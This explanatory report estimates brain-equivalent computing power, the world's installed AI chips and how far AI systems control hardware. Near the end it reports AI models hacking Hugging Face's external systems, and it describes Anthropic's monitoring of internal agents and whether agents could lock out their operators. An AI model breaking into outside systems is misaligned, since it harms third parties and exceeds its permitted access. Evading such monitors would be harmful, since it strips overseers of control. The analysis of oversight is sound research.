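Byrnes makes a similar comparison with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Running a piece of text through the model once forward and once backward, as in training, takes about 3 × 10^11 FLOPs. He supposes that the cortex runs at 10^14 FLOP/s, that a tenth of it handles language and general concepts, and that a thought lasts 0.3 seconds. A thought would then take 3 × 10^12 FLOPs, ten times the GPT-3 figure. The comparison assumes that one pass through GPT-3 resembles one human thought, which is hard to defend. Still, it counts against the idea that the brain gets vastly more out of each operation than software can.

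### The energy limit

Physics offers a ceiling of a kind. The Landauer limit on erasing a bit depends only on temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, it is:

k × T × ln 2 = (1.38 × 10^-23) × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3.0 × 10^-21 joules

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second. At body temperature, erasing a bit takes at least 3.0 × 10^-21 joules, so the brain can erase at most 20 ÷ (3.0 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Sandberg (2016) got about twice this limit because he used 1.3 × 10^-21 joules of heat per bit, less than half the value at body temperature.

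Converting erasures into FLOPs requires knowing how many bits a FLOP erases. If it erases only one, 20 watts would allow at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith puts this limit at about 10^21 FLOP/s for 8-bit FLOPs, and at about 10^19 for the way digital multipliers actually work. The textbook gate count gives a limit close to the latter, 9 × 10^18 FLOP/s, if each of the 730 gate operations in an FP16 multiplication erases about one bit.

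These figures are upper limits for a conventional digital computer running on 20 watts. They don't limit the FLOP/s needed to match a brain, because reversible circuits can in principle compute while erasing almost nothing, and because the brain need not be doing anything like FLOPs. Henry Markram, who led a large brain-simulation project, estimated that simulating every molecule in the brain in real time would take 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s, more than 50 million times the Landauer figure. The brain itself can run on 20 watts without breaking any law of physics because its molecules don't calculate their own motion, as a simulator would have to.

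Anthony Aguirre, who set the Metaculus question on this subject, has said he would be surprised if evolution had not brought the brain's real rate within a couple of orders of magnitude of the limit. Byrnes sees no basis for this. A nerve fibre carrying a spike uses energy in proportion to its length, although it only moves a bit from one place to another. A typical spike in the cortex releases enough heat for more than ten billion bit erasures at that limit, and Byrnes doesn't believe the spike does a comparable amount of unavoidable computation.

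Energy measurements support Byrnes. Laughlin and colleagues (1998) estimated that cells and synapses use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum energy for the information they handle. William Levy and Victoria Calvert (2021) found that the human cortex uses about 0.1 watts for computation, by which they meant combining inputs within neurons, and 3.5 watts, 35 times as much, for communication between neurons. If only the 0.1 watts powers erasures, the ceiling for the cortex drops to about 3 × 10^19 a second.

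Carlsmith thinks matching the brain is unlikely to require more operations per second than the figure derived from Landauer's limit. Several of the physicists and other experts he interviewed were confident of this, but he relies more on their judgement and on how much energy real hardware wastes than on the limit itself.

### Communication

If the brain spends most of its energy moving signals around, it may be better to measure its communication than its arithmetic. AI Impacts used traversed edges per second (TEPS), the unit of a benchmark in which a supercomputer searches a huge random network and follows every link. In a brain, the links are synapses, and a spike crossing a synapse counts as one traversal. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses, each crossed by 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, the brain performs at 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. The fastest computer on the benchmark in 2014, Sequoia,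 reached 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, near the bottom of that range.

This estimate uses the same inputs as the synapse count, so it doesn't test them, but it converts them to FLOP/s differently. AI Impacts found that eight top supercomputers had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

It is hard to see why the brain should have the same balance of arithmetic and communication as a supercomputer. That ratio reflects designers' choices, and adding arithmetic units to supercomputers without improving their networks would raise the estimate for the brain. Christiano compared the brain's communication capacity with that of a V100, a graphics chip from 2017, and found the brain's comparable or somewhat lower. The same reasoning would put the brain at 10^14 FLOP/s or less, so the two versions of the method differ by a factor of at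 least 100. Carlsmith reports both but checked neither.

The TEPS figure is more useful as it stands. AI Impacts describes it as a lower bound on the communication a computer would need to simulate the brain's connections and firing. Even if the brain's FLOP/s figure is low, the computer would still have to move this many signals.

### Which figure to use

Taking the four methods together, Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough for a machine with the right software to match a human brain. He puts the chance that it would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates.

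The estimates collected by AI Impacts vary much more widely, from about 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s. On Metaculus, the median answer to *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability turn out to be?* was 1.6 × 10^17 in November 2025. It has changed little since January 2023, when Byrnes recorded 3 × 10^17. It was 1.6 × 10^17 in October 2024 and 1.1 × 10^17 in February 2025. In a 2026 paper on the cognitive Kardashev scale, Sharma assumes 10^16.

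The Metaculus number is not fully comparable with Carlsmith's. Metaculus allows the question to resolve on either a full brain emulation or an AI that equals people by other means, so its number mixes the computing power needed to simulate a brain with the computing power needed to match its abilities. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, likewise warns that Sandberg and Bostrom's figures are for emulating a brain, which is different from replicating what it does.

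Byrnes's estimate is lower than Carlsmith's. He starts from 10^13 to 10^14 signals a second and allows one FLOP for each, which gives at most 10^14 FLOP/s. He calls this a very conservative upper bound, because programmers who understood the brain's methods could write them directly for a chip instead of imitating neurons. He thinks that might reduce the computation needed by a further factor of perhaps 100, though he admits he doesn't justify that figure. He gives a 75% chance that a single gaming graphics card from 2022, rated at 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, could run an AI at human speed that is as good at science as John von Neumann was. This estimate assumes several years of software improvement after the first such AI. His main doubt is that researchers might miss one of the brain's tricks and make up for it with more computation. Yudkowsky rejects biological benchmarks altogether.

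Critics on the other side point to how little anyone understands about brains. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the worm in a wide range of situations. Stephen Larson, who works on one such simulation, told Carlsmith that one should plan for the worst case under this much uncertainty. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter argued that evolution works by adding complexity, and that the complexity is there for good reasons.

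The difficulty of simulating the worm is a good reason to be humble about these estimates, but it isn't evidence for a high number. Those simulations seem to be limited by missing measurements of what the neurons do, not by computing power. Most figures above 10^17 estimate the computing power needed to simulate the brain in detail, whereas B is the computing power needed to match it. Dendrites and learning are exceptions, since either could raise B. A sensible B is therefore 10^15 FLOP/s, with a working range of 10^13 to 10^17 and a small chance of something much higher.

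### The brain estimate in gate operations

Converting B into gate operations requires a choice of precision, which some biological evidence can inform. Bartol and colleagues (2015) measured synapses in a rat's brain and found about 26 distinguishable sizes. Since log₂ 26 is 4.7, a synapse can store at least 4.7 bits. Some later papers give this as 4.7 states, which would be only 2.2 bits. Other researchers have estimated the resolution of a neuron's voltage at 6 to 7 bits, and have suggested that some synapses may have as few as two strengths. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough.

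Adding a synapse's strength to a running total at 8 bits takes 48 gate operations. An FP16 multiplication, the usual kind of arithmetic on AI chips, takes about 730 in the textbook circuit.

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | With 8-bit additions (gate operations per second) | With FP16 multiplications (gate operations per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 4.8 × 10^14 | 7.3 × 10^15 |
| 10^15 | 4.8 × 10^16 | 7.3 × 10^17 |
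| 10^17 | 4.8 × 10^18 | 7.3 × 10^19 |

The FP16 column is 15 times higher throughout. The 8-bit column fits the low estimate best, because that estimate uses exactly one addition per signal. The high estimate allows 100 FLOPs per signal for more complex models of the synapse, which would include multiplications. Each 8-bit multiplication takes about 400 gate operations.

Operations need to be counted the same way for brains and machines. An H100 performs about 10^15 FP16 FLOP/s, so if B is 10^15 FLOP/s, one H100 at full load is one brain-equivalent. If a forecaster counted the chip's gate switches, about 2 × 10^19 per second, and compared that with a brain built from 8-bit adders, the same chip would equal more than 400 brain-equivalents.

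## How much computing power machines have

With B at 10^15 FLOP/s, one H100 at full load is one brain-equivalent, so estimating C, the installed computing power, is close to counting chips. Nobody keeps a register of the world's computers, so forecasters have to estimate C. They can list devices and add up their speeds, count the chips companies have sold and subtract the retired ones, or multiply the electricity computers use by the operations they perform per joule.

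### Listing the devices

Hilbert and López made a detailed inventory of computing technologies, which AI Impacts (2016) summarises. They estimated the world's computing capacity at 7.3 × 10^14 instructions per second in 1986, 1.8 × 10^18 in 2000 and 1.96 × 10^20 in 2007. Capacity grew by about 81% a year over the whole period.

Most of the 2007 total came from application-specific chips, which do one kind of job and can't run arbitrary programs. General-purpose computers could carry out about 6 × 10^18 instructions per second, and application-specific chips had 32 times that capacity, or about 1.9 × 10^20. Only the general-purpose capacity would have been relevant to running a mind in 2007. The distinction is less helpful now, because AI chips are specialised for the arithmetic that AI needs.

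Based on its synapse count, one brain handles an estimated 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. If one instruction counted as one signal, the general-purpose computers of 2007 would have matched between 6,000 and 600,000 brains. This comparison is loose because computing a signal's effect may take many instructions.

An inventory takes a lot of work and soon goes out of date, so people sometimes extrapolate from an old one. In 2014 the researcher Vipul Naik extended Hilbert and López's series and estimated that all the world's computers running at full capacity could perform 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP/s. AI Impacts rejected this estimate because the hardware would have cost too much. The cheapest hardware cost about $1 per billion FLOP/s for each year of use, so even the low end of the estimate would have cost $10 trillion a year, about 13% of world output.

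Modern inventories also miss a lot. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 inventory of large AI systems, captures an estimated 10 to 20% of existing capacity. *AI data centers*, a site-by-site listing by the research group Epoch AI, covered an estimated 44% of global AI computing power across 86 sites by September 2026. Calculating these shares requires a separate estimate of the total, which for the supercomputer inventory came from chip production and sales. Inventories are more useful for locating machines and identifying their owners than for measuring total capacity.

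### Counting what companies sell

AI Impacts used sales to make a crude estimate of how much computing power machines had in 2015. It warns that the estimate is out of date and may have been inaccurate even for 2015, so the figure is of historical interest only.

AI Impacts started with that year's hardware spending, which market reports estimated at $300 billion to $1.5 trillion. At $3 per billion FLOP/s, the price of the cheapest hardware, that money would have bought 10^20 to 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s. AI Impacts assumed that hardware lasts three years, so it tripled the range to include earlier purchases. It then lowered the bottom of the range, because people had probably bought less in earlier years and didn't always buy the cheapest hardware. The new bottom was below Hilbert and López's count for 2007, and the world had presumably not lost computing power since then, so AI Impacts settled on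 a final range of 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

This implied growth of at most 25% a year after 2007. Hilbert and López had found 61% a year for general-purpose computers and 86% for application-specific ones between 1986 and 2007. AI Impacts found the change surprising and couldn't say what had caused it. Hilbert and López may have overcounted, or growth may really have slowed. With B at 10^15, the 2015 range is 200,000 to 1.5 million brain-equivalents.

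Epoch AI now makes a far more careful estimate, but for AI chips alone. It covers the main designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. For Nvidia, Epoch AI uses the company's comments on its earnings to divide each quarter's revenue among chip types, then uses prices to estimate how many of each type Nvidia sold. Nvidia's own shipment disclosures support the results. The estimates for Amazon are the weakest.

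Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by that of an H100. Google's TPU v7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Published totals have risen as newer data came in. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gave 17.1 million. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* put cumulative sales at roughly 20 million by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's January 2026 data covered only part of the last quarter of 2025, which probably explains much of the difference.

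Chips that have been sold may not be running yet. If installation takes one quarter, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, or about 16 million H100-equivalents. If it takes two quarters, about 12 million were running. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it reported that installation took weeks. However, Nvidia may book a sale to a server manufacturer well before the finished server reaches a data centre. Epoch AI therefore uses one quarter as its reference case.

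Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, but so far this makes little difference. In its quarterly table, all the chips sold in 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. If operators had scrapped them all, the total of 20 million would fall by only 8%. Retirements would matter much more if sales stopped growing, since new chips would then mostly replace old ones.

The count also leaves out phones, personal computers and ordinary servers, and the AI chips that Meta and Microsoft design for their own use. Omitting those chips causes only a small error, because the two companies make far fewer than Google and Amazon do. Ordinary computers that run no general intelligence matter only under the literal Hanson–Fox reading, and anyone using that reading would need a newer inventory than Hilbert and López's.

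Not every AI chip runs a frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab together used less than half of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest goes to uses such as smaller developers' language models and the systems that choose what people see on social media. C includes all of this computing power, and g removes whatever isn't general intelligence.

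### Multiplying electricity by efficiency

Electricity gives a total that doesn't depend on chip companies' accounts. Sharma's 2026 preprint uses this formula:

AI computing = φ × P ÷ PUE × η

P is the average power that data centres draw, and φ is the share of their computing that is AI-grade, meaning the kind of arithmetic machine learning uses. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a facility's total power divided by the power that reaches its computers, so dividing by it excludes the power used for cooling and other overheads. η is the number of floating-point operations the computers perform per joule.

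Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 4.7 × 10^10 watts. Sharma sets PUE at 1.3 and η at 10^12 FLOP per joule, and assumes that AI's share was between 5% and 30%. The low end is:

0.05 × 4.7 × 10^10 ÷ 1.3 × 10^12 ≈ 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP/s

With a 30% AI share, the estimate is 1.1 × 10^22. Sharma's range spans a factor of six, entirely because of the assumed AI share, and any error in the chosen value of η changes both ends in proportion. Sharma's paper is a single-author preprint.

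The choice of η is hard to defend in detail. Sharma's table of efficiencies runs from 5.9 × 10^10 FLOP per joule, for a supercomputer doing 64-bit arithmetic, to about 4 × 10^13 for the peak 4-bit rate of Nvidia's B200 chip, a nearly 700-fold range due mostly to number format. Sharma chose 10^12 to allow for the gap between advertised and real performance, and describes it as about an order of magnitude below the B200's peak 16-bit rate. In the table, that peak is 4 × 10^12, only four times higher, and includes the speed gained by skipping zeros. Sharma also cites cooling as a reason for choosing a low η, then counts it a second time by dividing by PUE.

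Chip sales provide a check on both assumptions. Epoch AI's January 2026 data on quarterly sales imply that an average of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents were in service during 2024, allowing one quarter for installation. Their rated power was about 2.3 gigawatts. Epoch AI says an AI data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, so these chips would have drawn about 4.6 gigawatts in total, including the rest of the data centre, or 10% of what all data centres drew. Sharma's range for the AI share therefore includes a reasonable value, though near the bottom.

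With a share of 10%, Sharma's formula gives 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP/s. This figure is meant to represent what machines sustain in practice, so it should be lower than their peak, but it is a third higher than the peak of the chips in service, which is about 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s at FP16. This is probably because Sharma applied an efficiency chosen for 2026 to the older chips of 2024. The two methods still agree fairly well, given how little they have in common.

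Newer chips have come closer to Sharma's value. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains the method, which uses the power needs of each Nvidia chip and the mix sold each year. Together, the capacity and chip count imply 0.9 × 10^12 FLOP per joule at FP16, or 1.8 × 10^12 at 8 bits, if every chip runs at peak speed. Sustaining 10^12 on that hardware is therefore plausible for 8-bit work but out of reach for FP16.

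Sharma's brain-equivalent figures should be treated more cautiously than the FLOP/s figures. At Sharma's 10^16 FLOP/s per brain, the 2024 range is 180,000 to 1.1 million brain-equivalents, and Sharma gives a midpoint of about a million. Later, the preprint puts the 2025 figure at "tens of millions", which the data-centre calculation doesn't support. For 2030, Sharma takes the International Energy Agency's projection of 945 terawatt-hours, raises the AI share to between 20% and 60%, and reports 10^7 to 10^8 brain-equivalents. With η unchanged, those inputs give 1.7 to 5.1 × 10^22 FLOP/s, or only 2 to 5 million brain-equivalents. Reaching 10^7 would require better chips or a lower estimate of the brain's computing power.

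Sharma focuses mainly on physical limits. If people devoted all the energy they use today, about 2 × 10^13 watts, to computing at 10^12 FLOP per joule, they would get 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s. That is 2 billion brain-equivalents at 10^16 FLOP/s each, or 20 billion at 10^15. Sharma also calculates that having one brain-equivalent for each of 10 billion people by 2035 would take half of today's energy use if chips became 10 times as efficient, 5% if they became 100 times as efficient, and less than 1% if they became 1,000 times as efficient.

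The preprint also contains scenarios in which the compute used for the largest single training run grows 3.5, 4.2 or 10 times a year. These are of little use for estimating the world's stock of chips. The fastest scenario would require chips to operate near the thermodynamic limit on efficiency by 2035, and Sharma treats it as a stress test.

### Peak speed and useful work

H100-equivalents measure the rated computing power of chips, but chips deliver less in practice. A chip may have no job to run for part of the day, and when it does have one, it may spend much of the time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Utilisation, u in the formula, is the share of time a chip is busy multiplied by the share of its rated speed it reaches while busy. If a chip is busy 80% of the time and reaches 40% of its rated speed while busy, u is 0.32. If C already excludes chips awaiting installation,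 lowering u for them as well would subtract them twice.

None of these counts measures u for the world as a whole, and u also depends on the kind of work. Epoch AI notes that H100-equivalents are most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit. Memory speed often matters more for generating text, so two chips with the same FLOP/s can generate it at very different speeds.

For that reason, Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index in November 2026, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. (Inference means running a trained model.) According to a headline finding in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If the index is accurate, each unit of 8-bit capacity could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, and FLOP/s would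 understate how fast useful capacity is growing, at least for agents.

A reasonable guess for u is 0.3, with a range from 0.1 to 0.6. An error in this guess would not matter much, because if computing power grows 2.5-fold each year, a threefold error moves the crossover date by 1.2 years. If u stays constant, its value does not affect the growth rate.

### How fast the total is growing

Epoch AI's January 2026 data showed quarterly sales growing 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. That period includes the rush to buy chips after ChatGPT's release. In October 2026, Epoch AI's Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You found growth of about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. Shipments of Google's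 TPUs by its supplier, Broadcom, showed no such lull, doubling between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents.

These are growth rates for sales, but the formula uses the growth rate of the stock. The stock tripled in 2025, from just under 7 million H100-equivalents to 20 million, so companies added about 13 million. If they add 2.5 times as many in 2026, or 33 million, the stock will reach 53 million, 2.7 times its size the year before. If additions grow by a factor of 2.5 again in 2027, the stock will grow by a factor of 2.6. The stock's growth rate thus approaches that of sales, so 2.5 is the better number for a forecast of more than a year or two.

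Other evidence points to about the same rate. In the supercomputer inventory, the computing power of leading AI systems doubled every nine months, which is 2.5-fold growth a year. Each year, companies put 1.6 times as many chips in their largest systems as the year before, and each chip was 1.6 times as fast. Epoch AI suggests that the world's total grows 2- to 3-fold a year. It notes that spending on AI hardware has been growing about 70% a year and that chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which together give growth of about 2.2-fold a year.

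This 2.5-fold annual growth can't continue indefinitely, for the reason AI Impacts gave against Naik. Capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If chips improve by 30% a year, spending must rise 1.9-fold every year to sustain the growth. It would then pass 13% of today's world output, the share AI Impacts found implausible in 2016, in about four years. This would take longer to become a limit if chips improved faster or if AI made the economy much larger. Otherwise, growth should slow noticeably by the early 2030s.

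### The figure for the crossover calculation

The best starting point is the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably operating at the end of 2025. An H100 does about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at 8 bits and 10^15 at FP16. Epoch AI says halving the width of the number format usually doubles peak speed, so the same count of H100-equivalents applies to both formats. At FP16, the format used to compare an H100 with a brain, the total is 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP/s.

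The low end starts from the 12 million given by the slower installation time. Most of Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips are uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so we divide by 1.5 to get 8 million. For the high end, we assume that every chip sold was already running and multiply 20 million by 1.5 to get 30 million. This range is cautious because errors for different chips should partly cancel.

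| Quantity | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed AI computing power, end of 2025 (peak dense FP16 FLOP/s) | 8 × 10^21 | 1.6 × 10^22 | 3 × 10^22 |
| Growth per year | 2-fold | 2.5-fold | 3-fold |
| Utilisation (assumed) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

With B at 10^15, the central figure is 16 million brain-equivalents at full load, or about one for every 500 people. At a utilisation of 0.3, it falls to 4.8 million.

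## Which machines, which humans and what counts as control

AI chips were doing 4.8 million brain-equivalents of useful work at the end of 2025, but that total includes work such as recommending videos and screening card payments, which is not general intelligence. To calculate the dominance ratio from this total, a forecaster has to decide which systems are general enough to count, when such a system controls a chip, and which humans' brains to include in the comparison.

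### Which systems are general enough

Under a fixed capability test, a system counts once it can do a stated range of things as well as people can. Hanson and Fox's bet, which requires intelligence of human level or higher, is closest to this. Such a test is hard to apply when its wording is vague. Metaculus' *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*, a forecasting question, sets the bar at "most or all core human cognitive capabilities". A model that writes better code than most programmers but can't run a project for months might have most of these capabilities but not all, and the question has no list of them to check against.

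Benchmarks measure narrower abilities more precisely. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models managed this about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Reproducing research is a prerequisite for doing original research, but a perfect score doesn't show whether a model can do original research.

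The argument in September 2026 over whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI shows how much the answer depends on the test. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", a benchmark of interactive puzzles that people can solve in full. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, and 62.7% with the standard software ARC Prize uses to compare models. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (2026) that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of such claims, disputed that Astra was AGI.

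A forecaster who required a score of 90% on ARC-AGI-3 would have started counting Astra's chips that day if the test allowed any software, but not if it required the standard software. A test based on office work would have excluded even a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that none of six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee when given real tasks from its own work. The gap between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores also means that a capability test applies to a model together with the software around it, so identical chips running the same model could count in one company's data centre but not in another's.

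A model's label is easier to check than its capability, so a forecaster could count every chip running a model sold as general-purpose, whatever the model is doing at the time. Many of these models spend their time on tasks like sorting customer complaints, but the criterion also counts a cashier's whole brain during routine work. The main weakness is that developers choose the label, so a company could raise R by calling a weak model general-purpose and installing it on more machines.

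The narrowest option is to count only brain emulations. They would be general almost by definition, but nobody can build one. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Horgan reports Hanson's view that building one would take cheap computers, scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and models of how every type of brain cell processes signals. Hanson said that none of these was good enough yet, but that all probably would be within roughly a century.

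Hanson concentrated on emulations because progress in other kinds of AI seemed slow. In Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he recounts that veteran AI researchers typically told him their own subfields had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human ability in 20 years. At that rate, the whole distance would take two to four centuries. Language models have since made that rate look far too slow, and a forecaster who counted only emulations would now leave out every AI chip in the world.

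Nobody has measured g, the share of useful machine work done by general intelligence. The five leading developers had under half of AI computing power, but that is only a rough guide to g, because smaller companies also run language models and some of the five developers' chips do narrower work. The table assumes that half of all useful AI computing went to models sold as general-purpose.

| Test | g, end of 2025 | Brain-equivalents that count |
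|---|---|---|
| Fixed capability test, if no model passes | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed capability test, if every general-purpose model passes | 0.5 | 2.4 million |
| Any model sold as general-purpose | 0.5 | 2.4 million |
| Brain emulations only | 0 | 0 |

If g is between 0.3 and 0.7, the middle rows would range from 1.4 to 3.4 million. Under the capability test, the count can rise from zero to millions within weeks, without any new chips, if a model passes and its developer moves customers onto it. That test still fits the criterion best, provided the forecaster writes it down before any model comes close to passing. The count by label is a useful upper limit.

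### Four readings of control

Hanson and Fox required control to be routine and "relatively-directly" exercised, which can be read in at least four ways. A system might count as controlling the hardware it runs on, chooses tasks for, can keep others from using, or legally owns. The table applies each reading to a different kind of system.

| System | Runs on | Chooses tasks for | Can keep others from using | Owns |
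|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot in a company's data centre | The chips running it | Almost none | None | None |
| Agent that schedules other agents | The chips running it | Its own chips and those of the agents it schedules | None, while its operator can stop it | None |
| Emulation that rents its own hardware | The rented chips | The rented chips | The rented chips, until the lease ends | None |
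| AI-run firm | The chips running the AI | All the firm's chips | All the firm's chips, unless shareholders replace the AI | None, because the firm owns them |

If running on a chip counts as controlling it, the control share c is 1, because AI already controls all the hardware it runs on. By this definition, a chatbot that does nothing until a customer types something controls the chips it runs on, just as a spreadsheet controls the laptop it is open on.

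Defining control as legal ownership gives the opposite answer. AI systems can't hold property in their own names under current law, so c is zero. It would stay at zero even if AI ran every company on Earth, as long as humans owned the shares. A change in the law could then raise c overnight without any machine behaving differently.

The problem with ownership is clearer for emulations, because they would be people in most respects. Hanson expects competition among copies to push an emulation's wage down to roughly the cost of renting and running its hardware. Training would add little to that wage, since a billion copies of one trained lawyer could split the cost. An emulation earning so little could hardly save enough to buy the chips it runs on, although Hanson thinks clans of copies might invest on their members' behalf. Emulations could therefore do nearly all the world's work while owning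 little of its hardware.

Hanson also told Gizmodo that supply and demand doesn't determine whether emulations would be slaves or fully autonomous citizens. An owner would choose a slave's tasks, while a citizen would choose its own. Even if the hardware, software and amount of thinking were identical, c would be near 0 in one case and near 1 in the other.

The number of emulations would not help us estimate their computing power. Hanson expects an emulation running twice as fast to need hardware that costs twice as much, and imagines speeds from a thousandth of human speed to a million times human speed. One emulation at the top of that range would use as much computing power as a billion at the bottom.

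Choosing a chip's tasks and keeping others from using it are both closer to what people usually mean by control, and a system can do one without the other. A scheduling agent may assign work to ten thousand chips all day even though its operator can shut it down with one command. An agent can also use machines that nobody assigned to it. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the external systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A break-in like this isn't routine, so it wouldn't count under Hanson and Fox's terms unless the agents kept the machines and went on using them.

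The formula defines c by who decides how the computing power is used. This is the task-choosing reading, which also seems to fit "routine" and "relatively-directly" best. Whether the AI can keep its own operators out is a better test of who would win a conflict. That test is stricter for systems that work under a human operator, so it gives a later date for them.

If control means choosing the tasks, the definition still needs a rule for how much choosing is enough. Suppose a manager asks an AI agent to make a website faster. The agent splits the job into 40 parts, hands them to other agents and decides how long each one may run. Although the manager chose the goal, the agent chose almost everything the chips did.

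### How one company grades delegation

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tried to measure this sort of delegation. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced a prototype R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI automates each one. At level 0, AI is absent; at level 1, it is occasionally convenient; and at level 2, it speeds up parts of a task that a person mostly drives. The table gives the higher levels, with Anthropic's figures as reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

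| Level | Division of labour | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D at this level or higher, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction, and a person makes the decisions | Over 90% |
| 4, leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves | 26% |
| 5, autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement | 0% |

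The control share for this company could therefore be 0, 0.26 or above 0.9, depending on the level at which a forecaster says the AI has taken over the decision. Level 3 is too low, because people still make the decisions. Level 4 is arguable, because Claude settles most of the details but a person can reject the result.

In February 2026, the share at level 4 was under 1%, so it grew more than 26-fold in six months. At a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, installed computing power would have grown only 1.6-fold over the same period. This supports the earlier worry that c could jump while chip production stayed on trend. But some of the jump may come from the way the index works. If a lot of work was already near the top of level 3, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved much of it into level 4 at once.

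Anthropic calculated the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI produced. Epoch AI calls its own ratings on the scale "quite subjective". The figure also comes from a single company whose staff build these systems and probably delegate more to them than most users do. The 26% figure is therefore unsuitable as an estimate of c for the world.

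METR, an independent AI safety research organisation, has since spent 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that human researchers were still in control and that much of the speed-up came from using AI as a research assistant. It also saw "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't retrace how METR reached these conclusions.

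METR's findings also show why AI's contribution to research is a poor measure of its control. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Both figures describe how useful AI is, and AI can be very useful while humans still make every decision.

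The automation index also measures work, whereas c is a share of computing power, and a task that Claude leads might use far more chips than one that a person leads. Anthropic's figures on safety work give a rough upper limit on the AI-driven share of its AI R&D computing power. During one week in July 2026, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI R&D and about 12% of the computing power for AI-driven R&D. If the total includes the AI-driven part, that part can't have been more than half of it, because 12% of half the total is already 6% of the total. If 4% of the remaining computing power went to safety, the AI-driven part was a quarter of the total. These are rounded figures for one week, and Anthropic calls them conservative.

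Anthropic also reported how closely it oversees its agents, which bears on whether they could keep people out. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. An online monitor checked all their actions before execution and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. Anthropic can therefore stop its agents, so on the exclusion reading they control nothing. But in practice most of the oversight is automated too, because people see very few of the individual decisions.

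### Which humans, and how much of each

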